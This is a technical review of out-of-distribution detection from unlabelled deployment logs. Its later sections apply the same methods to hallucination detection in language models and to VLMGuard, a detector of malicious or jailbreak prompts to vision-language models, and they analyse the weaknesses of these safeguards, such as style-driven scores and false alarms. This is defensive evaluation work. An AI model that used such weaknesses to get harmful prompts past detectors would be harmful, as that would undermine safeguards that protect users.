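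People can supply the missing information by labelling some of the deployment inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a gradient-based score to choose a small number of informative deployment images for people to label, then trains a classifier and a detector on the labels. The method is competitive with others when few labels are available.

As with SAL's candidates, labelling images that a detector has already rejected yields more fogged and novel images than labelling the same number at random. In the fog example, 200 random images from the log include about 40 fogged and 20 novel ones, while 200 images rejected by the detector that rejects both kinds include about 119 and 60. The user can add the fogged images to the labelled set under their true classes and use the novel ones as clean outliers. Because the rejected images overstate how common both kinds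 are, the user still needs a random sample to estimate their shares of the log.

If software can imitate the change, the user may need no new labels. For example, the user can add artificial fog to held-out labelled photographs and measure how many the detector rejects and how many the classifier gets wrong. If either number is high, the user can add fogged copies of the training photographs to the labelled set before retraining. The effect of a new hospital scanner on images is harder to imitate, so labelling some of the new images is safer.

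### Changed class proportions

A log can also differ from the training set because the mix of familiar classes has changed, even if the images in each class look the same as before. In the earlier example, where cats make up 10% of the labelled photographs but 20% of the familiar ones in the log at $\pi = 0.1$, the ratio $p_{\text{wild}}/p_{\text{in}}$ is 1.8 for a typical cat and 0.8 for a typical image of any other familiar class. If novel images are easy to separate, the best way to tell the log from the labelled set at $\alpha = 0.05$ is to reject all novel images and half of all cats.

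Such a detector rejects exactly 5% of labelled images and has an FPR95 of 0%, yet 47% of its alarms in the log are cats. The user can detect this with existing labels by checking which classes the rejected held-out ID images belong to. If nearly all are cats, a change in class proportions is a likely cause, although cats may also be harder to recognise.

Estimates of $\pi$ are just as vulnerable. The smallest ratio in this example is 0.8, so an estimator that subtracts it from 1 gives 0.2, twice the true novel share of 0.1. The error is far larger if one class almost disappears from the log. When a class falls from 10% of familiar images to 2%, its ratio is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the estimate of $\pi$ becomes at least 0.82.

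Label shift is a change in class proportions that leaves the appearance of each class the same, and Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) study its combination with a new class in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*. Let $P_k$ be the distribution of images of class $k$ and $w_k$ that class's share of the whole log. Then

$$P_{\text{wild}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k P_k + \pi P_{\text{out}}, \qquad \pi = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k.$$

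The labelled set provides a sample from every $P_k$, so only the shares and $P_{\text{out}}$ are unknown. The data determine the shares if each class has its own anchor set, a region that contains images of that class and no others. For example, if 40% of labelled cats and 7.2% of the log fall in the anchor set for cats, then cats make up 0.072/0.4 = 18% of the log.

A weaker condition also works. Suppose there are two familiar classes and two regions without novel images. The first class puts 60% and 20% of its images in these regions, and the second puts 10% and 50% there. If the regions contain 34% and 30% of the images in the log, the class shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ must satisfy $0.6w_1 + 0.1w_2 = 0.34$ and $0.2w_1 + 0.5w_2 = 0.30$. The only solution is $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 0.4$, which leaves $\pi = 0.1$. If the second class had 30% and 10% of its images in the regions, both equations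 would contain the same information about the shares, and many solutions would fit.

Once the shares are known, the user can weight the labelled images to match the log. Each class gets the weight $w_k/((1-\pi)p_k)$, where $p_k$ is its share of the labelled set. In the example, cats get a weight of 2 and all other images 0.89. The weighted set has the same distribution as the familiar part of the log, so the contamination model holds again. WOODS or a PU learning estimator can then use the weighted images instead of the original ones.

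Errors in the class shares add up. Best bin estimation, applied to one class at a time, overestimates a class's share if the top bin for that class contains other images. With ten classes, an overestimate of one percentage point in each lowers the estimate of $\pi$ by ten points, which is the entire novel share in this example. With 100 classes, an overestimate of a tenth of a point in each has the same effect.

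For a small number of classes, labelling a random sample of the log may be simpler and more reliable. With 500 labelled images, the user could estimate the share of cats to within about 3.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, and $\pi$ to within about 2.6. With 100 classes, the sample would contain only four or five images of a typical class, too few to set its weight. The user could then group similar classes and estimate one weight for each group, if the proportions within each group have stayed about the same.

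## Testing a detector when the unfamiliar inputs are unlabelled

Researchers can compute FPR95 on a benchmark because they know which test images are novel. Someone with a deployment log doesn't know which inputs are novel. Published error rates are a poor substitute because benchmarks differ from real logs in ways that mostly make detection easier. The user can still estimate a detector's error by comparing how many ID and wild inputs it accepts, and by labelling a random sample of the log.

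### How the shared benchmark makes detection easier

Because the program that Katz-Samuels and colleagues used draws new wild images at every training step, the novel share $\pi$ controls how often novel images appear, but not how many different ones there are. When the novel images were 300K Random Images, about 208,000 of them were available for training, and the 125,000 or so draws at $\pi = 0.1$ would include more than 90,000 different ones. A fixed log with the same 25,000 familiar images would contain only about 2,800. The results at low $\pi$ show what happens when novel images are rare in each batch, which is an easier problem than having collected few of them. (Textures has only 5,640 images in total, so there the supply is close to that of a fixed log.)

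The experimenters also use a single novel dataset in each run and split it at random between the wild data and the test set, which can put closely related images in both. For example, several SVHN images can be digits cropped from one photograph of a house number, so a random split may use one digit for training and its neighbour for testing. Du and colleagues avoid this by using SVHN's own training and test sets. Their error on house numbers is also close to zero, so the overlap probably mattered little, but it could matter a great deal in a real log with bursts of similar images.

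The familiar wild images may not have been new to the network either. WOODS trains on 25,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images but reaches up to 75.92% accuracy, almost the same as the 75.96% of a classifier trained on all 50,000. Halving the training set usually lowers accuracy by several points. One explanation is that WOODS starts from a classifier that was already trained on all 50,000 images, including those later used as unlabelled wild data. The paper says only that the starting model was pre-trained on CIFAR.

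SAL's filter errors fit the same explanation. Its threshold marks 5% of the labelled images as outliers, but it marked only 3.1% to 4.8% of the familiar wild images. A CIFAR-100 classifier mislabels about a quarter of the images it was not trained on and is less confident about the rest than about its training images, so a threshold set on the training images should mark more than 5% of new ones. In real logs, familiar inputs that were not used in training score as less familiar than the training images, and a detector can learn to reject them for that reason alone. If this explanation is right, the benchmark leaves out that difficulty. Both groups have published their code, so a replication could settle the question.

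The comparison with ID-only scores has the opposite bias, at least in theory, because the classifier behind those scores had twice as many labelled images. A real user would keep all the labels and add the log, but the benchmark doesn't test that combination.

Agreement between papers is also weaker evidence than it looks. The papers on WOODS, SAL and Medix report the same results, to two decimal places, for the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores. All three scores come from one trained classifier, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues give no standard errors for them.

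### Choosing settings without known outliers

In the stationary setting, Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned WOODS on known outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers. They kept 30% of each novel dataset for testing and used 30% of the remainder, or 21% of the whole, for validation. A real user has no such images and would probably get a higher error rate. This is less of a problem for the non-stationary results, because the validation outliers there were web images and the test outliers came from other datasets.

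Abbas and colleagues tuned both the batch size and the stopping tolerance of Medix for OOD performance, which again requires known outliers. SAL's filter threshold is set from ID data alone, but Du and colleagues don't explain in their training details how they chose the weight of the detection loss. Geng and colleagues avoid a hand-set threshold in LoD, but the user still has to choose the ratio of labelled to wild images in a batch. Changing that ratio changed FPR95 on Places365 by about seven points, which a user with an unlabelled log couldn't observe directly.

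In an appendix, Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe a way to choose settings without known outliers. Among detectors that each accept 95% of held-out ID inputs, the user keeps the one that accepts the fewest held-out wild inputs. This is the comparison suggested earlier for choosing between a filter and WOODS. The user doesn't need to know $\pi$, because familiar inputs contribute the same $(1-\pi) \times 95\%$ to every detector's acceptance rate on wild inputs. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem also covers this choice, again with the factor $1/\pi$.

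The method can detect only large differences between detectors unless the log is very long. Suppose $\pi = 0.1$, two detectors accept 10% and 12% of novel inputs, and the user has 10,000 held-out ID inputs and 10,000 held-out wild inputs. If half of the familiar inputs that one detector rejects are also rejected by the other, the standard error of the estimated difference is about three percentage points, which is more than the difference itself. With 100,000 of each, it falls to about one point. The best-scoring of many candidates also scores well partly by luck, so the user should measure its error again on inputs that were not used to choose it.

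### An independent test on apple leaves

Yixuan Li co-authored the papers on WOODS, SCONE and SAL, so tests by other people are especially valuable. Geng and colleagues tested WOODS and SAL on harder image sets, but they were proposing a rival method. Shah's comparison, published in May 2026, included no method of his own.

He used 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes, one for healthy leaves and four for diseases. He used 8,527 of them as labelled training images and put 1,505 in the wild set without labels. The outliers in the wild set were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of images of objects outside the ImageNet-1k classes, which ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

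The table gives AUROC on each set of test outliers, with FPR95 in brackets. Accuracy is the average over the five classes. "Clean" means the method trained on the same 1,600 outliers without any leaves mixed in.

| Method | Training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | none | 48.2% (100%) | 77.5% (94.2%) | 41.5% (100%) | 93.4% |
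| Energy | none | 51.6% (99.5%) | 77.7% (95.6%) | 40.4% (99.6%) | 93.4% |
| Separate yes/no output per class | none | 75.1% (90.4%) | 84.4% (66.0%) | 79.4% (74.5%) | 94.2% |
| WOODS | mixed | 77.7% (85.8%) | 87.4% (59.7%) | 76.2% (84.7%) | 91.6% |
| Outlier exposure | clean | 87.3% (55.1%) | 93.3% (27.6%) | 82.6% (84.7%) | 93.6% |
| Energy version of outlier exposure | clean | 93.8% (30.6%) | 94.2% (23.1%) | 95.2% (21.2%) | 92.3% |
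| Sixth class for outliers | clean | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 99.9% (0.1%) | 94.4% |

WOODS improves greatly on the softmax and energy scores, but so does a classifier trained without outliers that has a separate yes/no output for each disease class. This classifier is only slightly worse than WOODS on cars and textures, and it is better on flowers. Shah also scored images by the distance between their internal features and those of the five nearest training images. With the ordinary classifier, this gave an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers, again better than WOODS. Anyone considering wild data should therefore try several ID-only scores first, because beating a weak one is little evidence that the wild data helps.

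The baseline figure for flowers is uncertain. Shah reports an AUROC of 0.415 for the softmax score in his table but 0.58 in his text. Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of 0.415 into 0.585, so a sign error in one of the two calculations is a likely cause.

Shah concludes that the energy version of outlier exposure performs best, but he leaves the sixth-class method out of the comparison because it had labelled outliers. Outlier exposure and its energy version used the same images, also labelled as outliers, and the sixth-class method did better than both on every measure. One difference is that its training started again from the ImageNet weights, while the other two started from the leaf classifier.

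Its success suggests that the wild set contained enough information for a much better detector than WOODS produced. If someone gave every wild image the sixth label, as LoD does with its extra class, and drew all images equally often, about 15% of the leaves would be mislabelled. An ideal network would then put about 15% of its probability on the sixth class for a leaf and 100% for an outlier, which is an easy gap to detect. A real network might do worse, but the wild data would still contain enough information to rank the two kinds correctly. WOODS's poor result is therefore probably due more to its unstable training than to the mixture. Shah ran only small searches for settings on a single laptop-class processor, which particularly handicaps a method with so many settings. He also reports no variation between runs.

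The choice of ImageNet-O also limits the conclusions, because an orchard's log would more likely contain other crops, hands, soil and badly framed leaves than a curated set of unrelated objects. The test outliers came from other datasets, so the study covers only the non-stationary setting, where WOODS also did much worse on CIFAR-100. Shah set aside 400 ImageNet-O images for validation but reports no detection results on them, so we can't tell how WOODS did on outliers like those in its wild set. The familiar half of the wild set was also a random sample of the same leaf photographs as the training set. Although the photographs are from real orchards, the mixture is as artificial as the ones made from CIFAR.

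A more informative test would use a log from an actual deployment. People would label it after the detector had finished training, and the test inputs would all come from a later period than the training inputs.

### Estimating the error on a real log

A user can run a smaller version of that test:

1. Before training, set aside some labelled ID inputs and the most recent part of the log. Keep all inputs from one source, such as a video, on the same side of the split.
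2. Divide the held-out ID inputs in two. Use one half to set the threshold that accepts 95% of them, and the other to measure the accepted share $a_{\text{in}}$.
3. Measure the share $a_{\text{wild}}$ of held-out wild inputs that the detector accepts.
4. Label a random sample of the held-out wild inputs. Count how many are novel, which gives an estimate of $\pi$, and how many of each kind the detector accepts.
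5. Estimate the accepted share of novel inputs from the acceptance rates, and compare it with the count from the labelled sample.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with each new log.

Step 5 uses the earlier equation for $a_{\text{out}}$, rearranged:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \frac{a_{\text{wild}} - (1-\pi)\,a_{\text{in}}}{\pi}.$$

Let $s_{\text{wild}}$, $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_\pi$ be the standard errors of the two acceptance rates and of $\pi$. If the three estimates come from separate inputs, the standard error of $a_{\text{out}}$ is approximately

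$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{s_{\text{wild}}^2 + (1-\pi)^2 s_{\text{in}}^2 + (a_{\text{in}}-a_{\text{out}})^2 s_\pi^2}.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% interval. If the labelled sample is part of the same wild data, the user can instead account for the overlap by resampling the inputs many times and repeating the whole calculation each time.

The table shows an invented example with two successive logs. The user has 10,000 ID inputs for measuring $a_{\text{in}}$. From each log, the user also has 20,000 unlabelled wild inputs and a separate labelled sample of 1,000 inputs.

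| | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ID inputs accepted | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Wild inputs accepted | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| Novel inputs in the labelled sample | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Novel inputs accepted | 13 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Familiar inputs accepted | 853 of 900 | 817 of 900 |
| $a_{\text{out}}$ from the acceptance rates | 12.8% | −23.2% |

For the first log, the calculation is (0.866 − 0.9 × 0.948)/0.1 = 12.8%. The wild inputs contribute 2.4 percentage points to the standard error, the ID inputs 2.0, and the uncertainty about $\pi$ 7.8. The combined standard error is 8.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from below zero to about 29%. Treating $\pi$ as exactly 0.1 would reduce the margin to only six points and badly overstate the precision of the estimate.

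Counting errors in the labelled sample is more precise. The detector accepted 13 of the 100 novel inputs, which gives an interval of about 7% to 21%. At $\pi = 0.1$, the direct count is the better estimate for any detector that accepts less than about 40% of novel inputs, if the alternative is to use the same number of labels to estimate $\pi$. A longer unlabelled log doesn't change this, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about $\pi$.

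The acceptance rates are still useful because the user can track them every day without labelling anything. If they are inconsistent with the labelled sample, that is a sign that one of the assumptions has failed.

Labelling takes more work when novel inputs are rare. At $\pi = 0.01$, the user would have to label about 10,000 random inputs to find 100 novel ones. Labelling only the inputs that the detector rejects would find them faster, but it would miss the novel inputs that the detector accepts, which are the errors the user wants to count.

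### When the estimate is negative

The estimate from the second log is −23.2%, which is impossible for an error rate. Under the contamination model, a detector that rejected every novel input would still accept 0.9 × 94.8% = 85.3% of the log, but this one accepts only 83.0%. The standard error is now about 12 points, so the estimate is about two standard errors below zero. Chance could explain that, but two other causes are more likely.

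The first is that $\pi$ has risen. It would have to be at least 12.5% for the estimate to reach zero. If the new labelled sample had contained 130 novel inputs, the estimate would be 4%, and there would be no contradiction.

The second cause is that the detector rejects more of the familiar inputs in the log than of the held-out ID inputs. The labelled sample supports this explanation, because the novel share is still about 10% but the detector accepts only 817 of the 900 familiar inputs (90.8%), compared with 94.8% of the held-out ID inputs. Using 90.8% for $a_{\text{in}}$ brings the estimate back to 13%. Detection of novel inputs has not changed, but 49% of the alarms are now false, up from 35%. The classes of the 83 rejected familiar inputs can again help identify a change in class proportions. If they come from all classes, a new camera or a change in image processing is more likely.

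A user who rounded the negative estimate up to zero would miss this problem and might even take the zero for perfect detection. A plausible positive estimate can also be wrong. If the detector accepted 91.5% of the familiar inputs in the log and 40% of the novel ones, it would accept 86.35% of the log. With $a_{\text{in}}$ still at 94.8%, the formula would give 10%, a quarter of the true error. A user can detect this kind of mistake only with labelled inputs from the log.

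The labelled novel inputs can also be used to measure how well the detector handles kinds that were not in its training log. Suppose 80 of the 100 novel inputs in the second sample are of kinds that were in the log, and the detector accepts 4 of those 80 and 9 of the other 20. Its error is then 13% overall, but 5% on the old kinds and 45% on the new ones. Twenty inputs are too few for a precise figure (the interval runs from about 23% to 68%), but they are enough to show that the detector needs retraining on a newer log.

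## Applying the approach to language model inputs and outputs

A company that runs a chatbot logs users' prompts and the model's answers. Some answers are hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported), and some prompts are attempts to obtain harmful output. Researchers have trained detectors of both on unlabelled logs, using filters much like SAL's. But these filters have no labelled set of familiar examples to compare the log with, which changes what researchers can learn from it.

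### How HaloScope works

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, describe a log of questions and answers as

$$P_{\text{unlabelled}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{true}} + \pi\,P_{\text{hal}},$$

where $\pi$ is now the share of hallucinated answers. Their method has six steps:

1. Run each question with its answer through the language model and record the activations of one layer at the last token (a token is a word or part of one). This gives a vector $f_i$.
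2. Subtract the average vector of the whole log from each $f_i$.
3. Find the $k$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ along which the centred vectors vary most, using a singular value decomposition. Each has a singular value $\sigma_j$, which is larger when the vectors vary more in that direction.
4. Give each answer the membership score $\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2$.
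5. Mark answers that score above a threshold $T$ as hallucinated and the rest as truthful.
6. Train a small two-layer network on the activations to tell the two groups apart. Its output is the detector's score for new answers.

SAL measures distance from the average gradient of labelled data, whereas HaloScope measures it from the average of the mixture, so HaloScope relies on hallucinated answers being a minority that lies far from the rest. Suppose every truthful answer has an activation of 0 and every hallucinated one an activation of 1. If a fraction $\pi = 0.2$ of the answers are hallucinated, the average is 0.2, so truthful answers score 0.04 and hallucinated ones 0.64 (leaving out the weight $\sigma_1$). At $\pi = 0.7$, truthful answers score 0.49 and hallucinated ones 0.09, so the filter marks the truthful answers as hallucinated.

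### Results on question answering

Du, Xiao and Li tested HaloScope on LLaMA-2-chat (2023) and OPT (2022), two families of open models that are far weaker than current ones. The questions came from TruthfulQA (which invites common misconceptions), TriviaQA (trivia), CoQA (conversations about a passage) and TyDiQA-GP (reading comprehension). They kept a quarter of each dataset for testing and 100 question–answer pairs for validation, and used the rest as the unlabelled log. The table gives AUROC. All rows except the last use the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

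| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 56.77% | 72.13% | 69.45% | 78.45% |
| Lexical similarity | 55.69% | 75.96% | 74.70% | 44.41% |
| Semantic entropy | 62.17% | 73.21% | 63.21% | 73.89% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 67.95% | 63.61% | 51.32% | 80.38% |
| HaloScope | 78.64% | 77.40% | 76.42% | 94.04% |
| HaloScope with OPT-6.7b | 73.17% | 72.36% | 77.64% | 80.98% |

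Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it. Semantic entropy and lexical similarity sample ten answers to the same question and measure, respectively, how much the answers differ in meaning and how similar their wording is. Contrast-consistent search trains a classifier to give a statement and its negation opposite truth values. HaloScope outperforms the best of these methods by more than ten points on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, but by less than two on TriviaQA and CoQA. It also takes less compute to run than the sampling methods, because it needs only one answer per question.

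These figures depend on how the experimenters decided which answers were true. They counted an answer as truthful if BLEURT, a learned measure of text similarity, rated it similar enough to a reference answer. When they used word overlap instead, HaloScope's lead on TruthfulQA shrank from 10.7 points to 6.4, and the score for perplexity fell to 42.62%, which is worse than guessing.

A classifier trained on the same TruthfulQA answers with their labels reached an AUROC of 81.04%, only 2.4 points above HaloScope. But the test set has only about 200 questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of at least about three points. HaloScope's AUROC also rose from 75.50% with 500 unlabelled answers to 78.64% with 512, which suggests noise of this size, since twelve more answers are very unlikely to add three points.

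Du, Xiao and Li say that their method needs no manual annotation, but they had to know which answers in the 100 validation pairs were true to choose the layer, $k$ and $T$. These choices matter a great deal. Summing the scores from all layers instead of picking the best one reduced AUROC on TruthfulQA to 65.82%. Someone with a real log has no reference answers and would have to check about 100 answers by hand. They could also train a classifier directly on those 100 labels, but the paper doesn't compare the method with this alternative.

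### What a single unlabelled sample leaves open

The equation for $P_{\text{unlabelled}}$ holds for any log, because every answer is either truthful or not. It would hold equally well with "long" and "short" in place of "truthful" and "hallucinated". The contamination model in OOD detection makes a stronger assumption, that the familiar inputs in the log come from the same distribution as the labelled set. With only the unlabelled log, there is no second sample to compare it with, and even unlimited data cannot show which of the many possible divisions separates true answers from false ones.

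HaloScope therefore needs truthfulness to be one of the largest differences between answers in the language model's activations. Suppose a tenth of the answers are about law and, independently, a tenth are hallucinated. Legal answers are shifted by 5 along one direction of the activations and hallucinated ones by 3 along another. The variances along these directions are 0.09 × 25 = 2.25 and 0.09 × 9 = 0.81, so $v_1$ is the direction for law. With $k = 1$, the filter marks every legal answer as hallucinated, although nine in ten are truthful, and misses every hallucination on other topics. With $k = 2$, truthful legal answers still score higher than hallucinated answers on other topics. The user can reduce this risk by using the labelled validation pairs to pick a layer and a $k$ for which the score follows truth.

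False answers are also not necessarily unusual inputs. A right and a wrong answer to the same question about a treaty's date may differ by one digit, and the model's activations may be similar when it is right and when it is confidently wrong. No theorem in the OOD literature rules this out, because those theorems concern differences between distributions of inputs, while whether a date is correct depends on facts about the world.

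A user could supply the missing sample by collecting answers that people have verified. WOODS or a PU learning estimator would then apply, as long as the verified answers resemble the truthful part of the log in topic, length and style. Human-written answers may not be close enough. Du, Xiao and Li found that contrast-consistent search usually worked better when trained on the model's own answers than on human-written ones. On TruthfulQA, for example, the AUROCs were 67.95% and 61.27% respectively.

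### Adding a few labels

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) learns a single vector, starting from 32 labelled answers. The method adds this vector to the activations of a middle layer when the model processes a finished answer, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Training adjusts the vector until truthful and hallucinated answers form two tight clusters in the last layer. The method then gives the unlabelled answers provisional labels, adds the most confidently labelled ones to the training set and trains the vector again. On TruthfulQA it reached an AUROC of 84.2%, compared with 85.5% for full supervision.

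The labels show which cluster is truthful, whereas HaloScope can only infer this from distance. They also give an estimate of $\pi$, because the method assigns provisional labels in the same proportions as in the labelled set. With 32 answers this estimate is rough. If 30% of them are hallucinated, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. This margin is valid only if the user drew the answers at random from the log.

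Park and colleagues argue that a language model's ordinary activations often fail to separate true answers from false ones, and they show heavy overlap between the two in the last layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B. This overlap doesn't refute HaloScope, which works best with middle layers, but it shows that the choice of layer matters a lot.

### Malicious prompts to vision-language models

*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies HaloScope's method to prompts for vision-language models, which take an image and text together. Here the mixture consists of benign and malicious prompts, and the detector runs before the model answers. A score of the same form as HaloScope's splits the prompts into groups, and a three-layer network trained on those groups is the final detector. The results below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

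The mixtures were made from public benchmarks, with malicious prompts making up about 0.5%. The table gives AUROC with two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. For comparison, it includes GPT-5.4, when asked for the probability that a prompt would cause a harmful answer, and a detector trained on fully labelled data.

| Sources of the prompts | Malicious prompts in the log | VLMGuard, Qwen | GPT-5.4 | VLMGuard, LLaVA | Supervised, LLaVA |
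|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV and GPT4V | 80 of 16,103 | 98.06% | 94.18% | 96.58% | 98.03% |
| VLGuard and MLLMGuard | 4 of 981 | 94.37% | 86.41% | 91.94% | 92.17% |
| VLGuard and MSSBench | 6 of 1,281 | 91.95% | 87.62% | 90.47% | 88.14% |

VLMGuard does well here, but it outperforms GPT-5.4 partly because it had more information about what the benchmarks count as malicious. They define the term broadly, and some of the prompts with high scores are only requests for medical or financial advice. GPT-5.4 had to guess this definition from a short instruction, whereas Fang, Chen and colleagues chose VLMGuard's layer, $k$ and threshold using 100 labelled prompts from the same benchmarks. Those 100 prompts may well include more malicious ones than the four or six in the smaller logs.

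VLMGuard also chose which part of the layer to read by comparing results on the benchmarks. It used the output of the attention module for LLaVA and the output of the whole block for Qwen. If it had used the whole block for LLaVA too, its average there would have been 88.5%, the same as that of HiddenDetect, an earlier detector based on activations.

The detector may learn little from the malicious prompts in the log. In the mixture of VLGuard and MSSBench, the filter marked 20 prompts, of which five were malicious. Lowering the threshold until the filter marked 40% of the prompts still left AUROC above 90%. If that log also held only six malicious prompts, about 99% of the marked prompts were benign. With a single malicious prompt in the log, AUROC was still 88.16%. The detector may mostly be learning which prompts lie far from the average, a group that includes the malicious test prompts.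 A run with no malicious prompts in the log would show how much they contribute.

When malicious prompts are this rare, false alarms are a problem even with a high AUROC. On VLGuard and MLLMGuard, the detector catches 74.5% of malicious prompts when it rejects 1% of benign ones. Among 10,000 prompts at $\pi = 0.005$, it would catch 37 of the 50 malicious prompts and reject about 100 benign ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. The paper also reports a detection rate of 33.27% when the detector rejects 0.1% of benign prompts, but the test set has only 558 benign prompts, too few to measure a rate of one in a thousand.

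### Style and source as false signals

Fang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the leading directions can reflect the phrasing, length or style of an instruction. They tested this by translating benign prompts into another language and back, which changes the wording but not the intent. The reworded prompts had higher projection scores and overlapped more with the malicious prompts. The trained network kept the groups further apart, which is a good reason to train it instead of using the score directly.

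A detector could also succeed on the first mixture by recognising where each prompt came from, because every benign prompt comes from a collection of image captions and every malicious one from a different benchmark. When both kinds of prompt came from VLGuard, VLMGuard reached 91.06%, compared with 84.05% and 68.76% for two other activation-based detectors. Differences between sources therefore can't explain all of VLMGuard's performance, though they may contribute to its 98.06% on the first mixture.

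In a further test, they added 200 unusual but benign examination questions to the log and another 200 to the test set. The detector gave the questions in the test set low scores. But the log contained similar questions, so the result does not show how the detector would score a kind of benign prompt that was absent from the log. A user could check this by testing on benign prompts from a new product or customer group, and by measuring AUROC separately within each topic and range of prompt lengths.

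### What the theory covers

The SAL paper includes theorems about that method's errors, but they do not apply here because they concern gradients measured against a labelled ID set. The HaloScope paper contains no theorem, and Du's dissertation includes a theoretical analysis in the chapter on SAL but not in the one on HaloScope.

Fang, Chen and colleagues do prove a result about their score. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the average activations of malicious and benign prompts, and let $\alpha_k$ be the share of $\Delta^2$ that lies within the top $k$ directions. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the average score of malicious prompts exceeds that of benign ones by at least

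$$(1-2\pi)\,\alpha_k\,\Delta^2 - 2k\sigma^2.$$

The bound is useful only if it is positive. With $k = 10$, $\pi = 0.005$ and $\alpha_k = 0.8$, this requires $\Delta$ to be more than five times $\sigma$. The paper reports values of $\alpha_{10}$ between 0.80 and 0.89 at this $\pi$, but does not report $\Delta$ relative to $\sigma$, so it is unclear whether the bound is positive on these benchmarks.

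The factor $1-2\pi$ also means that the guarantee disappears once half the prompts are malicious, as in the example with activations of 0 and 1. An informal version in the paper's main text has $1-\pi$ instead, so this limit isn't visible there. Yet VLMGuard's AUROC was 95.78% at $\pi = 0.9$. One possible reason is that malicious prompts vary more than benign ones in the chosen layer, which would raise their scores even when they are the majority. In the theorem, differences in variance can only weaken the guarantee.

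A large gap between average scores is weak evidence about errors, as is Wang and Li's average distance between features. The theorem also leaves out the weights $\sigma_j$ in the actual score and does not cover the network trained afterwards. Blanchard and colleagues could bound a detector's error because they had a sample from the familiar distribution as well as the mixture.

### Transfer to other data and newer models

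Du, Xiao and Li used the directions from TriviaQA to score answers to TruthfulQA and got an AUROC of 76.26%, compared with 78.64% for directions from TruthfulQA itself. This suggests that the directions reflect more than the topics of one dataset. However, they then trained the final network on TruthfulQA answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well a finished detector works on new data. They acknowledge that a drastic shift between the log and later data still reduces performance. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation (2025)* also criticises HaloScope for taking its unlabelled data from the test distribution.

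VLMGuard's transfer test is stricter because it applies the trained network to different datasets. A detector trained on VLGuard and MLLMGuard reached 94.83% on JailBreakV and GPT4V, about three points less than a detector trained on those two datasets. But JailBreakV and GPT4V form the easiest of the three test sets. Gradient Cuff, which learns nothing from the log, reached 94.56% on it with the same model.

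*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors, including HaloScope, on 17 datasets with newer Llama and Qwen models. The tasks included question answering, summaries, code and the use of software tools. A detector's success depended on both the task and the model, so a result from one setting may not hold in another. Access to internal activations raised the best achievable performance but did not guarantee a gain. Two of the three researchers who developed HaloScope also worked on the benchmark, so it is not an independent test of that method.
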